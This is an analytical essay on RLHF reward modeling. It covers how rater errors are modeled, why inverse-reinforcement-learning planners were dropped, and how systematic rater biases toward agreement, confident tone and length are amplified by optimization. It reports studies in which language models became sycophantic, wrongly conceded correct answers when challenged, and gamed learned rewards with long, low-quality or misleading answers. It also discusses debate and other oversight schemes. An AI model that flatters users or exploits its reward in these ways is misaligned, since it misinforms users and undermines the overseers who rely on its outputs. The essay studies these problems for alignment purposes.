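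These precautions target known errors of AI judges, such as favoring an answer because of its position. As with the human raters of 2020, the researchers corrected for these errors while preparing the data rather than modeling them in the loss. A rationality model is still needed when a language model replaces human raters, because the judge's choices are still evidence about what people want, and interpreting them requires an assumption about how the judge errs.

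Rubrics dispense with comparisons altogether. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring an answer against a list of weighted criteria, such as whether a medical reply mentions when to see a doctor. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, one version of the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

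A language model usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion. This formula has no $\sigma$, because nobody is choosing between answers. It treats the criteria, the weights and the judge's decisions as correct, so if a rubric's writer overvalues thoroughness, that preference enters the reward without even an allowance for noise. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a mixture of the two approaches, in which the model compares its own answers in pairs using rubrics.

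Developers can often check mathematics and programming answers automatically, by comparing them with a known solution or running the code. DeepSeek relied on such checks for R1's reasoning training. Because no human rates the answers, this kind of training needs no model of human rationality. Such checks don't help with judging the tone of a letter or the quality of advice.

Developers of some of the most widely used systems disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) mentions human feedback, constitutional AI and the training of character traits, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes reinforcement learning in general terms. Neither gives a reward-model loss or rates of agreement among raters. Readers cannot tell from them whether the companies use a lapse rate, estimate the reliability of individual raters or correct for particular biases.

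## Why the explicit models were left behind

The researchers who brought reward modeling to language models between 2019 and 2023 did not explain in their papers why they left out the planners that IRL researchers had built, so we can only infer their reasons from what they and their colleagues wrote about related questions. They probably knew about the planners, at least at the start. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues thank Owain Evans, who had modeled the donut buyers, for reading a draft, and their footnote on discounting mentions inferring a person's discount function.

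### Judging without planning

Temptation and short-sightedness can affect every step of a demonstration, because the person does the planning. Raters who compare behavior that a robot or language model has already produced only say which result is better, so someone who can't land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander can still tell a landing from a crash.

Comparisons also avoid the risk of guessing wrongly which options a demonstrator considered, which Jeon and colleagues point out. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe choosing favorite photos from a display as a narrow task in which we can treat people as knowing everything about the situation.

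Models of planning horizons and false beliefs plausibly seemed irrelevant to rating text, but this is an inference. Christiano and colleagues gave different reasons for using comparisons. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but not demonstrate, and they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

The problem with this explanation is that an answer, unlike a photo, usually matters because of what happens when someone uses it. A rater who compares two pieces of advice about back pain has to predict which would help. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of judging whether an injury was medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Even short game clips could be hard to judge. The system trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level of the Atari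 game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips were confusing. Raters who judge finished work don't have to plan actions, which may explain why nobody modeled how temptation affects them. But they still have to predict consequences, so the fact that they judge finished work is a poor reason for leaving their beliefs out of the model.

### A loss that trains at any scale

The need to train large systems is the best-documented explanation. Christiano and colleagues describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. The earlier work they built on had handled small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that reward was a simple function of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues' robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari systems used no hand-chosen features. Wilson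 and colleagues (2012) had used Bayesian inference, but tested their method only on simulated answers drawn from their own model. Christiano and colleagues doubted that it would extend to complex tasks or real people.

The logistic loss is well suited to this. If $\Delta$ is the predicted reward gap in favor of the rater's choice, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)).$$

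When the network gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, training widens the gap between the two outputs' scores in proportion to the remaining 12%. Each update requires scoring only two outputs, regardless of the size of the network or the number of possible outputs.

Inference from demonstrations is much harder because the Boltzmann rule compares the chosen behavior with everything else the person could have done. The summaries in the 2020 work were at most about 48 word fragments long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about $10^{225}$ texts of that length. Jeon and colleagues note that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or look only for the single reward function, often a neural network, that makes the choices most probable.

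By 2017, learning a reward function from human comparisons was already cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor for 5,000 comparisons, at the US minimum wage. A method that had to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward function and every candidate bias could not have matched that price.

However, many corrections for human error take almost no extra computation. The lapse rate changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, which is just as easy to train, yet OpenAI's researchers dropped it when they moved to text. A separate rationality coefficient for each rater would add one number per rater. Scale explains the absence of planners that reason about their own future choices, but not the absence of these simpler corrections. Shah and colleagues' disappointing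 results with a trainable planner support this explanation for planners.

Some of these corrections have a problem that more computing power cannot solve. Suppose we think raters are biased toward long answers, and write

$$P(1) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_0 + b\,(\ell_1 - \ell_0)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length and $b$ is the strength of the bias. Gradient descent can fit $b$ easily. But a rater with reward $r$ and bias $b$ makes exactly the same choices as an unbiased rater whose reward is $r + b\ell$, so the comparisons cannot tell us whether raters overvalue length or people really want longer answers. Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

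### Modeling mistakes as the hard part

Two years before the comparison paper, its first author, Christiano, argued that this decision was the central difficulty. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thought it was still wide open.

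The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but he argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would let a machine imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the mistakes so that it can discard them. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes, "it's the main affair." He also doubts that writing an error model would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior. Nor could a machine learn one in the normal way, because training for accurate prediction rewards it for reproducing good and bad decisions alike.

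He acknowledged that simple error models had been good enough in narrow domains. A system could learn to drive from one place to another with such a model, but probably not to design a city or run a company.

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One observer assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that finishing matters less to her than avoiding a day's work. When she finishes on the ninth day, it infers that her choices were mostly noise, and its estimate of how much she cares about finishing returns to about where it began. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

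Steinhardt and Evans also explain how a richer model can predict behavior less accurately than a model that is wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about timing might predict only 98%, so a researcher who chose by accuracy would pick the model with the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans cite a precedent in language modeling, where simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure.

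They also doubted that the right data existed. To infer a long-term plan, an observer needs to follow one person for a long time, whereas internet services mostly have short records of many people. Services that do follow individuals record only their online activity. A student's visits to Wikipedia would appear in the record, but probably not the exam they were studying for.

The 2015 essay recommends paying more attention to modeling human mistakes, and the 2017 paper does not give the difficulty of modeling them as a reason for turning to comparisons. The order of events would fit Christiano having decided it was too hard, but neither text supports that explanation. Later theory offers some support for avoiding partly correct models. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), very mild misspecification can lead to very large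 errors in the inferred reward. That result was not available in 2017, and Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions.

Switching to comparisons doesn't avoid the difficulty of modeling human mistakes, because the logistic rule is itself a model of mistakes, one that treats them all as random noise. Christiano's argument about imitation also applies to a reward model, which is trained to predict what raters choose, including their mistakes. A system trained on comparisons can perform better than any rater could, as the backflipping robot did, but the raters' judgment still limits the goals it can learn.

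### Helping raters judge

Researchers can also help raters make better judgments instead of interpreting flawed ones. Error modeling takes the choice $c$ as given and changes the assumed $P(c \mid r)$, while assisted evaluation tries to change $c$ itself so that a simple rule describes it well enough.

Researchers proposed several forms of this. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modeling, in which people use systems trained on earlier feedback to help them evaluate the next system. Irving and Askell focus on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

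"AI safety via debate" gives the example of an AI assistant helping someone choose a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Without the debate, the person might have picked Alaska only because they thought a passport would take too long. An observer using an error model would need to represent that false belief to avoid inferring that the person prefers Alaska. In the debate, the second debater mentions the expedited service, so nobody has to model the belief.

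Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing argument would generally be the true one, because an honest opponent could expose a false one. They treated this as a hypothesis to test on people, and proposed starting without any AI by having people play the debaters. They announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Human error was still important to their program. They listed cognitive biases, missing knowledge and limited thinking time among the reasons that people answer badly, and cited earlier work on hyperbolic discounting. But they wanted to use what they learned to choose questions, judges and procedures, rather than to add terms to a formula for inferring rewards.

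Members of the group that wrote the comparison paper were also moving in this direction. Christiano coauthored the 2018 paper that proposed debate, and Jan Leike, second author of the comparison paper, led the work on recursive reward modeling. This is decent evidence that the group saw better evaluation as the way forward. These papers came a year later, so they can't explain the original choice of the logistic rule, although Steinhardt and Evans mention that Christiano had already proposed relying on the choices people make after reflection.

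Assistance works less well for biases that persist once people have the facts. Irving and Askell acknowledge that debate could amplify such biases. If a judge readily accepts claims that fit what they already think, a debater trained to win will learn to make those claims. Irving and Askell suggest that debate might help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it, though they call this only an intuition. Debaters have an incentive to look for a judge's biases, while an ordinary rater's bias affects only the answers that happen to trigger it. A good model of the judge's errors may therefore be more necessary for debate than for plain comparisons.

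### Good results on the available tests

The simple rule also worked well from the beginning. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched a system trained on the true reward on all eight of their simulated robotics tasks. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, feedback from human raters even produced significantly better results than feedback from simulated raters who made no mistakes, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results came from one run per task, and an author gave the feedback for two of the tasks. Still, these results would have given a researcher little reason to spend a year modeling the raters' biases.

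These tests had a score that didn't depend on the raters, which tests of language models usually lack. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Anyone could see from the game's score that the learned reward was wrong.

Summaries and advice have no such score. Researchers who trained language models on comparisons mostly evaluated the models by asking people which outputs they preferred. If these evaluators share a bias with the people whose comparisons trained the model, the bias makes the results look better. Good results therefore help explain why researchers kept the logistic rule, but they are much weaker evidence that the rule was adequate for language than for robots.

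### Whether "abandonment" is the right word

The explicit models were never in general use, so it is misleading to say that researchers abandoned them. In 2015, Christiano described the error models in IRL as very simple, ranging from random noise in the observations to random choices that favored better actions. Planners with temptation or false beliefs were a specialty within the field. Language-model researchers adopted a comparison formula that had never included temptation or false beliefs, and OpenAI's researchers dropped only the lapse rate. Some robotics researchers continued to study biased demonstrators into the 2020s.

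Robotics was also moving toward a single Boltzmann rule on its own. Jeon and colleagues collected the many kinds of feedback that robots can learn from and described nearly all of them with one formula:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options the person chose from. The function $\psi$, called the grounding, translates an option into robot behavior $\xi$ so that the reward function can score it. For instance, it translates switching a robot off into the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it on into the robot carrying on.

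Jeon and colleagues put much of the psychology into the options and the grounding, and leave the choice rule itself unchanged. Studies had found that people reward or punish a robot according to how it performs relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behavior the person expected over the behavior they saw. A robot that stands still has technically obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given.

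Using the same rule throughout makes different kinds of feedback easy to combine. If a person gives a demonstration, then a correction, then switches the robot off, the robot can multiply the three probabilities, each with its own $\beta$. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later. A separate bias model for each kind of feedback would have made this harder. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

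The demands of scale and the lack of visible planning seem enough to explain why researchers dropped the planning models. They more likely passed over the easy corrections because results already looked good and because they preferred to improve the raters' judgments directly. The argument that modeling human mistakes is too hard is the most fundamental, but the evidence that it changed what researchers did is circumstantial.

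### Whose mistakes count

In the IRL work on temptation, a mistake was a departure from what the demonstrator wanted, as when a smoker who wants to quit has a cigarette. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge on someone else's behalf, so it is less obvious what their choices should be compared with.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative group with the right to decide how the system should behave. What an error model would describe depends on the role.

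If raters extend the designers' judgment, an error is any departure from what the designers would have said. Designers can measure error by labeling some examples themselves, and reduce it by training, overruling or dismissing raters. Coyne places the OpenAI papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022 in this category, and quotes the InstructGPT researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". These researchers could correct raters directly, which may be another reason they did without an error model. But a bias that raters share with the designers doesn't count as an error.

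The case for an error model is strongest when ratings are used as evidence about facts, because raters can be wrong about those facts. Averaging ratings helps only when the raters' errors are independent and they are right more often than not. A majority of three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time. If a misleading answer reduces each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

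When designers ask what a community thinks, a rater who disagrees with the others is not necessarily mistaken. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% do not, the designers want to learn that split, and a model that treats the 40% as noise gets it wrong. Raters can still represent the community poorly or misreport its views.

Under the authority role, no independent standard exists by which the group's decision could be wrong. Coyne's example is jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which models every rater in the dataset and lets the developer choose which people should decide and in what proportions. It captures more about how raters differ than the logistic rule does, but it doesn't model their mistakes. A juror could still click the wrong button or misunderstand the question, so a lapse rate would make sense here too.

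Raters often don't know which role they have. Coyne notes that someone told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" might apply company policy, their own standards or those of their community, and he suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little. If he is right, some of what the logistic rule treats as noise comes from raters answering different questions, and clearer instructions would help more than a better model of their errors.

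### The case for richer models

Tan and colleagues accept that the Boltzmann rule is useful but argue that AI systems need richer models of bounded rationality to infer what people want. They also acknowledge that a list of known biases may omit important ones, and that learning biases from data is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

They propose assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. This one principle can then explain many apparent biases. A habit, for example, may be a way to avoid laborious planning when time is short.

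Suppose that reading two long answers in full takes a rater three minutes longer than skimming them and raises the chance of picking the better one from 70% to 90%. If the rater values a correct choice at 5 and a minute at 0.5, careful reading gains $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ but takes extra time worth 1.5, so the rater skims. If the answers are short and careful reading takes only one extra minute, worth 0.5, the rater reads them in full. These numbers are invented, but the model predicts when errors will become more common and why, which a single fixed $\beta$ cannot do.

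Tan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may also avoid the impossibility result, since a person who consistently pursues the opposite of what they want isn't making sensible use of anything. That seems right, but only because the assumption is normative, as Armstrong and Mindermann said it would need to be. It is also more plausible for errors like skimming, which saves effort, than for a smoker's craving, which doesn't obviously save anything.

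Their more radical claim is that people form preferences from more basic judgments. People judge an option by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weigh these against each other if they can, and only then choose. Sometimes the standards conflict so badly that neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. The logistic rule cannot represent this and can only predict a 50% chance of choosing each option, as it would if they were equally good.

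## What systematically biased raters do to the learned reward

Suppose raters overvalue some feature of an answer, such as how confident it sounds. Let $r$ be the reward they would assign without this bias, and $b$ the amount by which they overvalue each answer. They then choose the first of two answers with probability

$$P(1) = \sigma\big((r_1 - r_0) + (b_1 - b_0)\big).$$

A standard reward model has no term for $b$. It gives each answer a single score $\hat r$ and predicts $\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_0)$. If a fraction $p$ of a very large number of raters choose the first answer and the model predicts $q$, the average loss is

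$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Since $\sigma$ gives a different probability for every gap, the prediction matches the votes only if $\hat r_1 - \hat r_0 = (r_1 + b_1) - (r_0 + b_0)$. For this to hold for every pair of answers to a prompt, the scores must be

$$\hat r = r + b + \text{constant}.$$

The fit therefore recovers the sum of the reward and the bias, and the two can't be separated using the votes alone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the main step for a broad class of choice rules that includes the logistic one. The result is exact if there are unlimited comparisons, the network can fit any scores, and raters' choices come from one score per answer. When the last condition fails, the error can be harder to predict. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which, on average, raters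 favor one group of answers but the fitted scores are higher for the other.

### A vote of 62% becomes odds of 148 to 1

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A is better by 1, but raters overvalue B by 1.5. Raters therefore favor B by 0.5, so it wins $\sigma(0.5) = 62\%$ of the votes and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. A language model is then trained on this reward with a KL coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$, starting from equal probabilities for the two answers. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, so B becomes $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as A. Without the bias, A would have been $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as B.

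Raters who are noisy but unbiased, with a rationality coefficient of 0.5, would pick A 62% of the time, and the trained model would prefer A by 148 to 1. Two raters agree on this pair 53% of the time in both the biased and unbiased cases, so we can't use agreement rates to tell which kind of rater we have.

When raters are systematically biased, more data increases confidence in the wrong answer. The true gap between A and B is +1, but the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about −0.9 to −0.1 with 100 votes and from −0.54 to −0.46 with 10,000.

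The simple corrections from earlier work don't help either. If we assume that 10% of votes are random, we attribute some of A's votes to lapses, and the inferred gap in favor of B grows from 0.5 to 0.56. If we fit a separate rationality coefficient for each rater, it multiplies the entire sum $(r_1 - r_0) + (b_1 - b_0)$, so a shared bias keeps its sign for every rater.

Some biases are easier to handle because they come from how the comparison is set up. Suppose raters add 1 to the reward of whichever answer they see first. If the order is random and one answer is better by 1, the better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% overall. The fitted reward gap is then 0.8 instead of 1. Randomizing the order makes this bias act roughly like noise, but it can't do that for a bias that depends on the answer itself.

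Differences between raters can also cancel out. If half the raters overvalue A by 1.5 and the other half overvalue B by 1.5, A still wins 65% of the votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging reduces the effect of stress on raters when it pushes different judgments in different directions. If stress persistently pushes them the same way, averaging does not remove the effect, even when the raters work independently. The paper proposes ways to look for such a shift but has no data showing that one exists.

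### Why accuracy on new votes does not reveal the bias

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts held-out comparisons. In the example, developers using this test would choose the biased model over one that had learned the true reward. The biased model scores B above A and predicts 62% of the held-out votes correctly, which is the best any model can do on this pair. The model with the true reward would predict A and be right 38% of the time. Its average loss would be 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the biased model and 0.69 for a coin toss.

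Holding out whole raters, as Ouyang and colleagues did, instead of individual votes would reveal a bias peculiar to a few people, but not one that the new raters share. Detecting a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't come from the same kind of judgment, such as a verified fact or the result of running a program.

Some newer reward models are language models that write a critique of both answers before choosing one, so their reasons can be checked as well as their choices. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20–30% of such models' correct choices came with flawed critiques, for example praise for an answer's structure when the important difference was a factual error in the other answer. With only two options, a model can often make the right choice for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues judged critiques by their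 similarity to critiques that people had written, and rewarding that similarity in training improved the models. But this standard also depends on human judgment, so a critique that praises confidence will pass if the human critics also admire confidence.

### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A real prompt has many possible answers, some of which share the feature that raters overvalue. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with what a user believes even when the belief is false. They divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. With the best policy for a learned reward $\hat r$, their result can be written as

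$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\lambda} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\lambda} \mid \text{correct}]}.$$

The averages are over answers from the model before training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the last fraction exceeds 1. If optimization is weak (large $\lambda$), this roughly means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers.

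Shapira and colleagues remark that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, because such a model rarely agrees with the mistake. How much protection this gives depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model agrees 1% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training raises the odds of agreement from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so the trained model agrees 60% of the time. A model that initially agreed one time in a million would still agree only about 0.015% of the time after training.

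Strong optimization also gives great weight to rare answers with high scores. Suppose that agreeing answers all score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 2. The average correction scores only 0.1, so weak optimization favors agreement. At $\lambda = 0.1$, however, the few high-scoring corrections have so much weight that the trained model favors correction over agreement by about 1,100 to 1. If a few unusually persuasive wrong answers score highest, strong optimization favors those instead. We therefore can't predict for certain what a strongly optimized model will do from the average bias measured on ordinary answers.

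These formulas describe the best possible policy for the reward. Real training only approximates that policy, because the network and computing time are limited, so odds like 148 to 1 indicate how strongly the reward pushes the policy, not how a particular chatbot will behave.

### Raters' taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic model that predicted the raters' choices from these features:

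$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which answer has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight.

The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive one. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

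A small bias of six points in rater votes can have a large effect on a trained model. A feature that raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56% adds 0.24 to its learned reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best policy makes that answer about 11 times as likely as an otherwise equal one without the feature.

The features were based on GPT-4's judgments and the data were observational, so the apparent preference for agreement could partly reflect something the 23 features missed. Sharma and colleagues therefore also ran a more direct test. They collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that agreed with a user's misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released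 in 2023, preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

This comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Some may have chosen the agreeing answer because they mistakenly believed it, rather than to please the user. These two causes call for different remedies, but both affect what the reward model learns.

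Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 answers according to the Claude 2 reward model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. Two kinds rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, although the model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage. Raters reward truth as well as agreement, so the outcome depends on whether the available answers offer more truth or more agreement.

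Sharma and colleagues compared the answers picked by a reward model with those the same model picked when a request for truthful answers was added to the start of the conversation it scored. The answers picked with the added request were less sycophantic. The model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated, but training on raters' choices had made those scores depend on other things as well.

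### How common the tilt is

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor answers that agree with the user. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question and added a wrong guess. In others, the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them with three reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rates were similar for all three models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

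On most prompts, then, the reward favored correction. The figure also mixes agreement with style, because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and did not control for length or warmth, so an encouraging tone could account for some of the difference. All three reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones that outsiders cannot test.

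They then generated fresh answers with another language model and picked the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts. Larger values of $N$ led to more agreement on prompts where the earlier scores had favored agreement, and to less on the other prompts. This result was likely because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the experiment adds evidence that a reward model's preference for or against agreement, measured on one language model's answers, carries over to another's.

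Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that collecting ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models. A person who rates answers to their own question may share any misconception in it, whereas a separate rater often won't.

Claude 1.3, one of the assistants that Sharma and colleagues examined in 2023, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. Those assistants are now outdated, but later models have also been sycophantic. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a 2025 study found that a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The tests differ, so these figures don't show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen, and they predate the models released in 2026.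 They also come from tests of finished assistants, so they don't separate any effect of rater bias from the effects of the rest of training.

### When agreeing is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of one of two answers, and a user who is right 60% of the time prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should now be 61% sure of its original answer. Moving toward the user is correct here, so a test that counts every such movement as sycophancy will overstate how sycophantic the assistant is.

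*BASIL* (2025) tests whether a model is learning from the user or deferring too much. It measures how far the model's stated probabilities move when someone else holds a belief, and how much further they move when the user holds it. It also compares the movement with what Bayes' rule would allow.

Some people also want agreement for its own sake. Someone who shares a poem they wrote for a friend may prefer encouragement to criticism, and a rater who picks the warmer reply may be right about what they want. In that case the term we called $b$ belongs in $r$. The argument is much weaker when a user asks whether unused muscle turns into fat, one of the questions in Shapira and colleagues' data, because a pleasant wrong answer misinforms them about something they asked to know.

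If a developer decides that agreement with false beliefs is a mistake, the reward can include a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

$$\max\left(0,\; \lambda \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\lambda} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\hat r/\lambda} \mid \text{correct}]}\right).$$

If B in the earlier example is the agreeing answer, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 148 = 0.5$. Subtracting it makes the two scores equal, so the trained model gives each answer half the time, as the starting model did, and training doesn't amplify the bias. Recovering the true preference for A would require subtracting the full bias of 1.5, which can't be calculated from the learned reward, the formula's only input.

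The penalty also requires a detector for agreement and a way to tell which users are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. They did not test their penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

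### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Raters like answers that agree with the user, and how confident an answer sounds also affects what they notice in it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers who didn't know about these instructions marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table gives the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

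| Style of answer | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate, but by the researchers' count they were the least accurate. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error across five styles, or about 60 per style, so chance could explain some of the rise from 12.5% to 24.6%. They also acknowledge that their own judgments were not strictly unbiased. Even so, the crowdworkers reported only about a tenth as many errors as the researchers in assertive answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious ones.

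In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error and another group to rate the overall quality of the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Checking facts takes effort, so raters who don't check carefully have to judge by what they notice immediately.

Raters' judgment of one quality also affects their judgment of others. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it, although it was no less accurate. A reward model trained on a single overall score can't separate the original judgment from its effect on the others.

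Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may also sound more confident. The effect on error detection is stronger evidence of bias because the researchers deliberately changed the style and could compare raters' judgments with their own fact checks. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive at a given level of quality than models trained in other ways. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

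### Long answers and controlling for length

Crowdworkers in the same study preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A reward model can turn this preference into a rule that longer is better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 example in which a language model came to write lengthy, lower-quality answers after training on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

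Length is a natural bias to correct because it's easy to measure. A researcher can add a separate length term to the logistic rule, as in the earlier example, then train the language model on only the rest of the score. This works only if something keeps the rest of the score from depending on length, such as a requirement that the two be uncorrelated. For R1, DeepSeek instead changed the data to reduce length bias, by balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

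People may prefer a long answer because it covers more of what they need. Suppose that raters' choices imply a value of 0.5 for every extra 100 words, of which 0.3 reflects useful detail and 0.2 reflects a habit of mistaking length for effort. Removing the whole 0.5 from the learned reward would undervalue long answers by 0.3 per 100 words, a larger error than the original overvaluation of 0.2. To separate useful detail from bias, the researcher needs evidence other than the raters' choices, such as whether people given the longer answer do better at the task they asked about.

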